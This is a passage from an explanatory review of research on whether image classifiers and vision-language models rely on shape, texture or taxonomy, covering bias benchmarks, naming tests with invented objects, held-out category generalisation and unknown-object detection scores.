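(A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring ones.)

Disrupting local shape did the most damage in every row, especially to the standard ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues take this as evidence that such networks rely mostly on local shape, but the changes to the images were not equally strong. By their own measures, the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Part of the difference between the columns may therefore reflect how much of each cue was lost. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet.

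Their tests with two cues weakened at once are more persuasive. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour. The standard ResNet-50 still lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the images had less texture, while people lost 2%. The model depends on texture much more than people do, though texture may not be the cue it depends on most.

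By contrast, Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks are texture-biased because of their architecture and that more data will not remove the bias. The two ResNet-50 rows are evidence against a fixed bias, because the networks share an architecture and differ only in training. When Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, the networks relied most on colour for medical images and were more sensitive to texture for aerial and satellite images than for everyday photographs. The features that decide a label therefore depend heavily on what the network was trained to distinguish.

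But Kayyam's argument also concerns the use of global shape, and the table is hard to interpret on that point. If a network still recognises an animal after a shuffle, it can do without the overall arrangement, but this result does not establish whether it could recognise the animal from the arrangement alone.

### Why the same network scores 0.77 and 0.49

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the cue-conflict test. It gives a standard ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly even between texture and shape, while the older test gives 0.77. The two tests use different images, categories and calculations.

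REFINED-BIAS uses separate images for shape and texture. The shape images show an object's inner and outer contours as white lines on black. The texture images consist of small patches cut from an object's interior and rearranged so that no outline remains. The images come from 6,000 photographs in 20 categories. Ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass and iPod, supply the shape images, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry and brain coral, supply the texture images. People named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87% of the time.

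The scoring uses the network's full ranking of labels instead of only its first choice. If the correct label has rank r_i for image i, then

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

so a correct label in first place earns 1, in second place 1/2 and in hundredth place 1/100. The texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

Kim and colleagues do not separate the effects of the new pictures and the new scoring, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. On REFINED-BIAS images, the first choice of the convolutional networks was correct for 46% of shapes and 63% of textures. Under the old formula, these averages give a texture bias of 63/(46 + 63), or 0.58. The texture bias for cue-conflict images, with first choices from the full list, was 0.84. Changing the pictures and categories alone therefore makes a large difference. These are averages over many networks,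 so they can't precisely explain the drop in ResNet-50's score.

The scores also measure different things. A score of 0.77 means that the texture usually prevailed over the shape when a picture contained both cues. A score of 0.49 means that the network recognised the outlines of hourglasses about as well as scraps of strawberry, but it could still follow the texture whenever the two cues disagreed. The even score also depends on the choice of categories, since Kim and colleagues selected ones that can be recognised from a single cue. They report that the preference score gave mixed results when they included less distinctive categories.

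They validated the test by checking whether training methods intended to encourage the use of shape raised models' shape scores on it. The methods raised these scores, and did so more consistently than on the cue-conflict test. This is good evidence for the test only if the methods improve the use of shape, which is uncertain.

### The same pieces in a different order

Doshi and colleagues masked the background texture in cue-conflict images, so that texture filled only the object's silhouette. The object's shape did not change, but shape bias, measured with a correction for accuracy, rose substantially across 86 networks. The increase was about as large as the one from training on images with altered textures. A higher shape bias can therefore come from weaker texture in the test images, without any improvement in how the network handles shape.

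Their own test uses visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. They made each pair with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates what to remove to make the current picture more like a wolf. It then rearranges the pieces and estimates what to remove to make the result more like an elephant. It puts the second estimate back into the original order, adds it to the first and uses the sum to update the picture. After the last step, the pieces can form either animal.

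The test has 72 such pairs, covering nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly, so random guessing succeeds on one pair in 81 (about 1.2%). Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a network that only counted the pieces would give the same answer twice and score zero. Doshi and colleagues call the result the configural shape score.

| Network | Training | Pairs correct |
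|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 77.8% |

BagNet-33 is a useful control because each of its features responds to a window of at most 33 pixels. It could have exploited the seams between neighbouring pieces, but its low score suggests that the seams provide little useful information. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the same network is right 61.3% of the time. Small local patterns are therefore enough to label most photographs correctly, and accuracy on photographs is weak evidence of whether a network has registered the whole shape. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have similar ImageNet accuracies, 76.4% and 75.0%, but their configural scores differ by 54 percentage points.

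Several methods that raise the shape bias had little or no effect on this score, including training on images with altered textures and adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with small pixel changes chosen to mislead it. Kim and colleagues also found that adversarial training did not increase the use of either cue, although it greatly raised the shape preference on the older test.

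Doshi and colleagues also used the anagrams to study what makes two pictures similar inside a network. They compared three kinds of pair: a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces, a wolf and an elephant made from different pieces, and two wolves made from different pieces. In ResNet-50, the wolf and elephant made from the same pieces had the most similar representations at every layer. In EVA-CLIP, a large vision-language model, shared pieces affected similarity in the early layers but not in the last, where the two wolves were the most similar pair.

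This result bears directly on whether classifiers rely on features or taxonomy, because the test sets local appearance against category. ResNet-50 followed local appearance. The EVA-CLIP result is more ambiguous, because two wolves share a body plan as well as a category. Attributing the result to category would require a test with two wolves in such different poses that their outlines resembled each other no more than they resembled an elephant's.

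### Global shape in more than 200 networks

Doshi and colleagues found that the best networks approached human performance on anagrams. A study led by Biyu J. He of New York University, published in *iScience* on 17 September 2026, was less favourable to the networks. According to Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, the team took pictures of common objects, such as cats, butterflies, cars and corn on the cob, and altered their global shape, internal parts and texture separately, then tested people and more than 200 networks on the altered images. When only global shape could identify the object, every kind of network tested did worse than people.

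Because the study compared many networks, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one design. Voss gives no scores, however, so the gap could be narrow for the best networks and wide for the rest, which would fit the anagram results. According to Voss, the study's leading explanation is that training on large photograph collections favors learning textures. Comparing networks that are already trained can't confirm this hypothesis.

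Rhein-Zeitung's *Mensch besser als KI* (2026), a German news report from the same week on the same weakness, mentions cats that AI mistook for a "crossword puzzle", which is an ImageNet category. Few categories could be further from cats in a taxonomy, but one example does not show how common such mistakes are.

### Training with language

Networks that learn from both images and text do well on most of these tests. Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP came closest to people overall and kept 75.8% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, compared with 76.3% for people. They also cite *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), by Gavrikov, Lukasik and others, as evidence that vision-language models use shape in a more human-like way. On REFINED-BIAS, all three versions of CLIP that Kim and colleagues tested favoured shape, but the older test detected this preference in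 only one of them.

It is less clear that language is the cause. DINOv2 learned without any text, yet it also favoured shape on REFINED-BIAS and got 61% of the anagram pairs right. DeiT, a transformer trained without text, kept 73.0% of its accuracy in Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test, almost as much as CLIP. Vision-language models also tend to learn from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and their training differs in other ways, so comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of language from these other influences.

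Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, come closer to isolating language, because they add it to the training of an ordinary classifier and leave the pictures as they were. In one version, a language model with fixed weights turns a written description of each category into an embedding. The classifier then has to minimise

L = L_class + λ (1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²

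where L_class is the usual cross-entropy loss, N is the number of pictures in a batch, and λ sets the influence of language. S_v is a table of how similar each pair of pictures is in the network's features, and S_l is a table of how similar the descriptions of their categories are. If the descriptions of horses and zebras are close together, the extra term pushes pictures of horses and zebras closer together too. The other version has no extra term, and instead passes the visual features through a fixed block of a language model on their way to the classifier.

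Gowda and colleagues made cue-conflict images from a smaller dataset related to ImageNet and found that both versions shifted the network from texture towards shape. They report the shift only in a chart. The test also has the weakness that Doshi and colleagues exposed, so the network could be using texture less without using shape any better.

A control experiment suggests that the content of the descriptions matters for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, the classifier reached 95.1% accuracy with the correct descriptions and 94.8% with none. When Gowda and colleagues assigned the descriptions to the wrong categories, accuracy dropped to 93.1%. They report this control for three datasets but not for the cue-conflict images, so the shift towards shape could have come from the content of the descriptions or just from the added constraint.

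Here, as with soft labels, the designers supply the relations between categories. Descriptions also mix how categories are related with how they look, so the text for "zebra" may be close to the text for "horse" because both mention hooves and a mane.

### What follows for unseen objects

All the objects in these tests belong to seen categories. Even when the image shows a cat with an elephant's skin, the classifier has labels for both animals and has learned from photographs of each. None of the experiments measures what the classifier does with an object for which no label is correct.

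The test images also don't look like photographs. White contours, shuffled squares and generated anagrams may cause a network to make errors for reasons unrelated to the intended cue. Most of the tests also treat shape as an arrangement of lines or parts in a flat picture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that shading and attached shadows also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints, and tests these cues with 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures.

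For standard networks, the cue-conflict results support the feature account's prediction that a new surface can change an object's label. Five of the 16 categories are animals and eleven are manufactured objects, so 110 of the 240 possible pairings of shape and texture combine an animal with a manufactured object. A network that follows the texture on 70–80% of trials therefore very probably often labels an animal shape as a manufactured object, or the reverse. The support is weaker for images whose shape was hard to see.

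Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture may be the most relevant, though the shape bias formula discards them. When Kim and colleagues allowed any ImageNet label, about three-quarters of the convolutional networks' first choices were of this kind. These cases closely resemble classifying an unseen object, since the image fitted none of the network's categories well. Sorting these answers by taxonomic distance, and separately by visual similarity, would test the two accounts more directly than the shape bias does.

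The results also suggest that different networks will label the same unseen object differently. Without a label for zebras, ResNet-50 might choose "tiger", because it depends heavily on small parts and surfaces. SigLIP is much better at recognising how parts are arranged, and might choose "horse".

Comparing the same two networks on dolphins as well would help to distinguish the accounts. If visible features determine the label, a network that is better at whole shapes should be more likely to call a zebra a horse and a dolphin a shark. If training has produced features for whole branches, such as mammals, the network should label both animals better. Experiments that give networks invented objects with new names come closer to this situation, because the network then has to extend the correct label to things it has never seen.

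## Tests of how labels extend to new kinds of object

Psychologists have long used invented objects to study how children extend a new word. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax" and asked which other objects were daxes too. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog*, the dax was a U-shaped piece of blue wood about two inches across. Of the seven other toys, some were larger or smaller, some were cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. The children mostly gave the name to toys of the same shape.

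An invented object, such as a "dax", belongs to no taxonomy, so a child can extend its name only by its perceptible properties. Which properties the child uses can still depend on the broad kind of thing the object seems to be. When Jones, Smith and Landau put eyes on such objects in 1991, three-year-olds extended the name to objects that matched in both texture and shape. Children's preference for shape may come from experience, since over 70% of the nouns that two-year-olds know each refer to things of similar shape.

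Researchers have since run tests of this kind on networks. Other researchers train a network to recognize a broad group, such as dogs, from only some of its members, and then test it on the rest.

### Naming from a single picture

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the children's test for Inception, an ImageNet classifier. They discarded its labels and kept the features from its last layer. They then gave the system an unnamed picture and two named ones, one matching it in shape and the other in colour. The system gave the unnamed picture the name of whichever named picture had the closer features.

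The system chose the shape match in 68% of trials with photographs of toys from the children's experiments, and in 97% with photographs of real objects on white backgrounds. A matching network, which adds a trained module for comparing pictures, chose the shape match in 70% of trials with the toys and 100% with the real objects.

The higher figures are less informative than they look. In one of the real-object trials, the unnamed picture showed a silver tuning fork, the colour match was a silver guitar capo and the shape match was a black tuning fork, so the shape match was also the category match. The toys avoid this problem because they belong to no familiar category, but there were only ten sets, each photographed against five backgrounds.

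Neither set of pictures tested texture, so the results don't conflict with the preference for texture that Geirhos and colleagues found with cue-conflict images.

Ritter and colleagues also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. On the toys, the copies chose shape 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Their accuracy on ImageNet was nearly identical and had no clear relation to how often they chose shape. So two classifiers that are equally accurate on seen categories can extend a new name to different objects.

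### How much change a name survives

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models an object with a made-up name, altered the object step by step, and tested whether the models still applied the name. The models could reject the name, which isn't possible in tests that force a choice between two names.

One test used 90 objects generated with an image model. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair or a humpback whale. Thirty combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, or a lion's shape and a bird's feathers. The other thirty were new designs assembled from lists of silhouettes, materials and surface details. Even the familiar objects were given new names. The chair, for example, was called a "blomwich".

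Tür and colleagues then altered the pictures of each object in up to 11 ways. Five were simple image edits: noise, shrinking, pixelation, compression and a change of colour. The other six changed the texture, the background, the drawing style or the object's shape, or added or removed parts. Each alteration was applied repeatedly, for up to 20 levels, taking the picture further from the original each time. A golden retriever might lose its legs, ears and tail one after another, and finally its torso. The collection has 19,176 images.

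They tested three models with publicly available weights (Qwen-2 VL 7B, Idefics-3 8B and Molmo-2 8B) and two commercial ones (GPT-4o Mini and Gemini-2.5 Flash), using three methods:

- In the naming test, the model saw the original object with its new name, four similar-looking distractors with their own captions, and finally the altered object with a blank to fill in.
- The probability test used the same pictures but measured how likely the model considered the new name. For a name made of N word fragments t_1 to t_N, the score was (1/N) Σ log P(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}, C), where C stands for the pictures and text already shown. Only the three open models allowed this.
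- In the rating test, the model saw just the original and the altered object, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the new name.

Thirty people also did the rating test. Each judged 80 pairs of pictures, and three people judged each of the 800 pairs.

In the naming test, models used the new name least for familiar objects and most for invented ones. GPT-4o Mini was especially likely to keep using the ordinary names of familiar objects. Children similarly resist a second name for something they can already name. A model that recognises something familiar in an unseen object may therefore not use a new name it has just been given.

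Adding or removing parts caused the largest drop in both human and model ratings of whether a name still applied, followed by deforming the shape and making the drawing cruder. Changes of colour or background had little effect on most models, although Molmo-2's ratings fell below 5 for changed colours. Texture changes also had some effect on GPT-4o Mini and Molmo-2. Across 56 combinations of alteration and level, the rank correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o Mini.

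The models nevertheless extended the names much more widely than people did. By the tenth level of part removal or shape deformation, people's average rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. The high correlations do not show this difference because they compare only the order of the ratings.

Some of the over-extension may come from the models' general tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues gave Qwen-2 VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. Its most common rating was 3, but it gave 30% of the pairs a 6, agreeing that the two objects could share a name. The human participants rejected every unrelated pair used as an attention check. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be more selective.

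By the last level, people rated altered invented objects about two points lower than altered familiar ones, while the models rated the two almost the same. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think familiar categories have an underlying identity that survives changes in appearance, whereas the models rely mostly on visual similarity. On this view, people still consider a horse without its tail a horse, but they don't know which parts of a newly invented object are essential.

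The image generator altered invented objects more readily than familiar ones, so the same level of alteration may be a larger visible change for an invented object. This could explain part of the difference in human ratings. But the models were given the same pictures, and their ratings should have fallen too if they followed visual similarity closely. In a manual check of 100 alteration steps, 18 either failed to make the intended change or made an unwanted one as well.

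### Sorting the same images in four ways

The features a network uses to extend a name also depend on which differences it represents most strongly. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) measured this with Clevr-4, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains one to ten objects that share a shape, texture and colour. Shape, texture, colour and number each have ten possible values and vary independently, so the same images can be sorted into ten groups in four equally valid ways.

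Vaze and colleagues extracted features from ten trained networks and used k-means, a standard method that gathers nearby points into clusters, to divide the images into ten groups without any labels. They then compared the groups with each of the four sortings. Because the clusters have no names, the score uses whichever pairing of clusters and categories gives the most matches:

accuracy = max_π (1/N) Σ 1[c_i = π(y_i)]

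where c_i is the cluster of image i, y_i its correct category, N the number of images and π a pairing of categories with clusters. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Random clusters would score slightly above 10%.

| Network | Training | Texture | Colour | Shape | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 13.2% | 15.2% | **76.8%** | 12.9% |
| ConvNeXT-B | ImageNet labels | 13.4% | 12.1% | **83.5%** | 13.1% |
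| ViT-B/16 | Labels from a larger ImageNet | 11.8% | 11.7% | **96.2%** | 13.0% |
| SWaV | Images only | 13.1% | 12.1% | **65.5%** | 18.9% |
| MoCoV2 | Images only | 13.0% | 12.3% | **77.5%** | 18.8% |
| DINO | Images only | 16.0% | 11.5% | **86.2%** | 13.0% |
| iBOT | Images only | 14.4% | 11.5% | **85.9%** | 13.0% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 11.6% | 11.6% | **98.1%** | 12.8% |
| MAE | Images only | 15.1% | **64.7%** | 13.5% | 13.9% |
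| CLIP | Images with text | 12.4% | 12.3% | **78.7%** | 17.9% |

Nine of the ten networks sorted mainly by shape. The other, MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, sorted mainly by colour. Even the standard ResNet-50 sorted mainly by shape, although such networks usually follow texture in cue-conflict images.

The two results are compatible. Clustering follows the largest differences between the features of a set of images, so it depends on how much the shapes and textures in that set vary. A cue-conflict test measures which cue has more influence when a network chooses among categories it has learned. Shape in Clevr-4 also includes local shape, such as the corners of a cube, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks depend heavily on local shape. Sorting by shape therefore doesn't require a network to recognise the arrangement of a whole object.

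A few labels can change how a model groups images. In another experiment, Vaze and colleagues labelled some images from five of the ten categories in one sorting, such as colour. They then trained a model further to group the remaining images, including those from the five categories without labels. A model that started from DINOv2 reached 87.4% for colour and 76.5% for texture, whereas clustering its original features gave 11.6% for each. About two-thirds of the images to be grouped came from the five new categories, so the model could not have reached these scores on the labelled categories alone.

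New textures remained difficult to classify. The best method that Vaze and colleagues tested on a small network trained from scratch reached 99.0% accuracy on labelled textures but 55.5% on new ones. *GET* (2024), which starts from CLIP and adds text information, raised accuracy on new textures to 85.5%. Which features a network uses to group new objects thus depends partly on the labels it has received and partly on how well it learned to represent those features in earlier training.

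### Learning a group from some of its members

Real categories belong to a taxonomy, unlike the invented objects and computer-generated scenes. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) combined ImageNet categories into broader groups and trained networks to recognise each group from half of its members. For example, a network learned "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears, and was then tested on polar bears and brown bears.

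Santurkar and colleagues could not use WordNet's groups as they stood, because some contain objects that look very different. Umbrellas and roofs, for example, are both "coverings". WordNet's levels are also uneven, with 25 times as many entries under "dog" as under "cat", and some categories have more than one parent. The team removed abstract groups, moved categories of similar breadth to the same level and gave each category a single parent. They then made four tasks and split the members of each group at random.

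The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on new photographs of seen members and on photographs of unseen members. For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the network's final layer, using labelled photographs of the unseen members.

| Task | Example groups | Seen members | Unseen members | Unseen members after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | Mammal, furniture | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
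| Entity-30 | Carnivore, fruit | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | Bear, ape | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | Fence, ball | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Random guessing would be right less than 8% of the time on any of these tasks, so the network extended its groups to many new members. But its accuracy fell by 29 to 46 percentage points, even though it was trained directly on the group labels. If learning a group reliably produced features common to all its members, the drop should have been much smaller.

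In the notation of the leopard-print sofa example, retraining changed only the weights w and left the features z the same, yet much of the accuracy returned. The network therefore already had features that could identify many of the unseen members, but it gave more weight to those typical of the members it was trained on. For example, a network trained on grey and Arctic foxes as foxes, and on coyotes and red wolves as wolves, might give too much weight to white fur and call a white wolf a fox. Santurkar and colleagues report accuracy rather than individual errors of this kind, so we don't know how often a misclassified object looked more like the wrong group than its own.

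Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether training on images with altered textures helped, and found that it made generalisation worse. On Living-17, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 63% of its accuracy when tested on unseen rather than seen members of each group, while one trained on altered textures kept 55%. The researchers suggest that texture may be important for recognising these groups. The result is a counterexample to the idea that a network must ignore texture to generalise well.

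People took a simpler version of the tests, in which they saw 20 pictures from each of two unnamed groups and then sorted new pictures into those groups. Their accuracy was only slightly lower for kinds missing from the examples, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-group tests, the best network, DenseNet-121, did better than people on kinds it had seen but worse on unseen ones. However, many participants would already have known some of the animals missing from their examples, such as polar bears, whereas the network had no labelled pictures of them.

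These figures describe networks available in 2020. Later work has improved results on BREEDS by training networks to agree with human similarity judgements. Comparisons with newer models need care because a model trained on a huge collection of web images may already have learned about the held-out members. If it has, its score no longer measures how well it extends labels to unseen kinds of object.

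The BREEDS benchmark is poorly suited to testing whether classifiers extend labels by visual resemblance or by taxonomy. Santurkar and colleagues built it on a category tree reorganized around visual characteristics, which makes its groups fairer for testing recognition but removes many of the cases where the two accounts disagree. In a further test, accuracy was lower on unseen members that were farther in the tree from those used for training. Either account would predict this, because the tree is arranged partly by appearance.

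### Withholding the name of the group

A vision-language model may also have taxonomic knowledge from text. For example, its language component may have learned that crows are birds, even if nobody has labelled a picture of a crow "bird". Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, tested whether a model could apply such knowledge to pictures.

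Xu and colleagues connected two networks that had been trained separately. DINOv2 turned each picture into features, and Qwen3, a language model, answered questions. A small network called a projector translated the features into a form Qwen3 could use. They trained only the projector, so the other two networks stayed unchanged.

The data contained 17,336 pictures in 1,216 specific categories, such as crow or koala, which belonged to 53 broader groups. During training, the model answered yes-or-no questions about what a picture contained. Xu and colleagues withheld group names in two ways. They removed some links between categories and groups at random, so the model might learn to call crows birds without being taught the same for parrots. They also removed whole group names, including all 53 in the strictest version. In that version, the model learned "crow" and "parrot" from pictures but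 never encountered "bird" in its visual training.

The model could still apply the withheld names to new pictures. With Qwen3-8B and no group names in training, its macro F1 score, which weights performance on "yes" and "no" answers equally, was 78.4 out of 100, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. When Xu and colleagues replaced the trained language model with one whose weights were random, in tests with smaller language models, performance without group names dropped close to chance. DINOv2 had never learned from text, so the connection between "crow" and "bird" must have come from the language model.

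Xu and colleagues next tested whether the model simply applied the rule "if it is a crow, it is a bird". They trained new versions with deliberately wrong labels. In one version, they swapped labels within groups, so pictures of penguins might be labelled "crow". In the other, they swapped labels across groups, so pictures of kayaks might be labelled "crow" and pictures of hummus "cardinal". Both versions kept the words in the same groups, but only the first kept similar-looking things together.

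| Labels used in training (Qwen3-8B) | Macro F1 for withheld group names |
|---|---|
| Correct | 78.4 |
| Exchanged within groups | 79.8 |
| Exchanged across groups | 50.0 |

Swapping labels within groups made no noticeable difference, but swapping them across groups reduced performance to about the level of random yes-or-no answers. A rule based only on words would have worked equally well in both cases. One plausible explanation is that the projector learns to map similar pictures to nearby points in the language model's internal space. If those pictures are labeled with bird names, that whole region becomes associated with "bird". If the bird names are spread across pictures of unrelated things, such as kayaks and hummus, no such region can form.

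Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ordinary differences between groups. They measured how alike the pictures in each group were by averaging the similarity of their DINOv2 features, and the model did better on groups whose members looked more alike. How well the language model knew the group's members from text had no detectable effect. The random language model's failure suggests that knowledge from language was still needed, but among groups that a trained language model already knew, visual resemblance predicted whether it could apply the name to pictures better than knowledge from text did.

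In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues exchanged labels between entire groups, for example giving pictures of school supplies the names of birds. Each set of pictures remained as visually coherent as before. The score for withheld names was 51.5 with the exchanged labels and 57.5 with the correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues treat 51.5 as above chance because always giving the more common answer scored 34.7. However, random answers could score close to 50, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that labels extend to new kinds of object whenever the pictures are visually coherent.

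### Comparing the two designs

Tests with invented objects isolate features well because a model has no taxonomy to rely on. These tests show that a model can extend a name from a single example, and that the older vision-language models in the Dax study gave more weight to an object's structure than to its surface. Because invented objects have no relatives, the tests can't show whether a model would extend a name to a close relative rather than a distant lookalike.

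Tests with held-out members include relatives, but these usually look alike. BREEDS therefore shows how far a learned group extends, but can't tell whether appearance or taxonomy is the reason. The label exchanges by Xu and colleagues come closer to separating these causes. They support the view that in vision-language models, language supplies the relation between a category and its group, and resemblance among the pictures allows the model to use it. An ordinary image classifier has no language component, so the result can't be assumed to apply to it.

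A more direct test would teach a model a new group name using dogs, horses and hippopotamuses, then check whether it extends the name to a dolphin but not to a shark. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a vision-language model might struggle to do this from visual features alone, even if its language component had learned that dolphins are mammals. A model that first named the dolphin and then reasoned in words might succeed, but only if "dolphin" were already a seen category.

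## Tests of whether unknown objects are recognised as unknown

A classifier with no label for dolphins could label one "unknown" instead of "shark". To test this, researchers train a network on some categories, then test it on pictures from both those categories and others, checking whether a score computed from the network separates the two groups. An unseen object goes undetected when the network responds to it much as it does to a known category, which could happen because the two share visible features or because they are closely related.

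### The maximum-logit score and AUROC

The simplest detector compares the highest of the network's logits with a threshold:

S(x) = max_k s_k(x)

In the invented network, a real jaguar scored 12, the leopard-print sofa 6 and a faint patch of spots 2. With a threshold of 8, the network classifies the jaguar as known and the other two as unknown.

Suppose two more jaguars score 9 and 5, the second because it is partly hidden by a bush. A threshold of 8 now rejects the partly hidden jaguar, while a threshold of 4 accepts all three jaguars but also the sofa. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of known images that the detector accepts against the share of unknown images that it accepts.

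The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Three jaguars and two unknown images make six pairs. The jaguar scores higher in every pair except the half-hidden jaguar and the sofa, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not measure whether the network labels the known images correctly.

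Dietterich and Guyer trained networks on six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and tested them on all ten. The maximum logit separated known from unknown categories with an average AUROC of 0.883. With ten known and ten unknown categories from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.757. The highest softmax probability did slightly worse, at 0.878 and 0.726.

### Missing features or new ones

A low maximum logit could mean that the object lacks features of the known categories, or that it has features they lack. The sofa's logit for jaguar was 6 points below the real jaguar's. Weaker spots lowered it by 2 points and weaker fur by another 2. The cushions, which the jaguar lacks, lowered it by the remaining 2. Dietterich and Guyer's 2022 Familiarity Hypothesis is that in real networks the missing features account for most of the difference and the new ones for very little.

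Their first evidence comes from a network trained on six CIFAR-10 categories. Images from those categories activated about 10 features above a level of 1, while images from the other four activated about 6.

Some of those features might respond to the background, so Dietterich and Guyer ran a second experiment on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the exact area of each object. They trained a classifier on eight categories, including dogs, birds and trains, and held back seven, including cats, sofas and buses. They then replaced the object in each picture with a heavily blurred copy and left the background alone. If a feature's activation changes, the feature must depend at least partly on the object. For each feature j and category k they calculated

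OO(j, k) = average of (z_j before blurring − z_j after blurring)

over the pictures of that category. A feature with a value above 0.02 is a "presence" feature, which weakens when the object disappears. One with a value below −0.02 is an "absence" feature, which strengthens. Either kind can have a positive or negative weight for the category, which makes four types.

To measure the effect of each type on a novel object, Dietterich and Guyer took each feature's average contribution to the logit in known pictures, subtracted its contribution in the novel picture, and added up the differences. The last column gives the results for image 838, which had the lowest maximum logit of the 857 novel pictures.

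| Feature type | When the object is blurred | Weight for the category | Logit lost on image 838 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Weakens | Positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Strengthens | Negative | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | Weakens | Negative | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | Strengthens | Positive | 0.050 |

The first two types indicate that something familiar is missing, and they account for 98% of the loss. Image 838 is an extreme case, but positive presence features also explained nearly all the variation in score across the 857 images. In the highest-scoring novel images, these features contributed more than in an average image of a known object. A detector based on the maximum logit would accept those novel images as known.

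The method can miss features that known objects don't activate, because it sorts features by their behaviour on known objects. Blurring a jaguar, for example, hardly changes a cushion feature that jaguars never activate. The method would count such a feature as neutral and leave it out of the table, although this is the kind of evidence of novelty that should be unimportant if the hypothesis is right. Dietterich and Guyer report the same conclusions with the cut-off at zero, which assigns nearly every feature to one of the four types, so the omission probably doesn't explain the result. Blurring also leaves the object's boundary in place, so the experiment may miss features that respond only to the outline.

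### Hidden objects and crowded pictures

If the score measures familiarity, hiding a known object should make it appear unknown. Dietterich and Guyer compared novel PASCAL objects with known objects before and after blurring the known ones. The AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, close to chance. This matches the prediction, but the test was lenient because "unknown" is a reasonable answer for an object whose interior is heavily blurred. A known object that is only partly hidden, such as a dog behind a fence, would make a better test.

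The hypothesis also implies that a detector should consider only the features relevant to each category. The Mahalanobis method instead measures how far all of an image's features lie from each category's average, and weights them the same way for every category. Its AUROC was 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and 0.540 on CIFAR-100, far below the maximum logit's. In another test on CIFAR-100, Dietterich and Guyer added 80 categories to the training data, none of them among the ten unknown categories. This raised the maximum logit's AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. They had predicted the improvement because they expected more categories to produce more informative features, but more labelled data might help almost any detector.

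A picture with one familiar and one novel object should cause the opposite error. The familiar object keeps the maximum logit high, so the classifier misses the novel one. Dietterich and Guyer suggested locating the objects first and scoring each separately, but did not test this.

Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Building One-class Detector for Anything*, ran such a test with CLIP, a vision-language model, instead of a plain classifier. They tried to distinguish ImageNet photographs that contained a dog and something else from photographs of dogs alone. Scores for the whole image hardly separated the two groups, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.58. They then used a second model to find each object and took the difference between the highest and lowest object scores. This raised the best AUROC to 0.69, and the same method reached 0.88 in a matching test with birds.

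The whole-image scores failed as predicted, but they also failed to separate the mixed pictures from pictures without a dog (AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.52), which doesn't fit the prediction. If the dog's features had kept the scores high, this should have been easy, since the best of these scores separated ordinary pictures of dogs from other things almost perfectly. Familiarity alone therefore doesn't explain why whole-image scores fail on crowded pictures.

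### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

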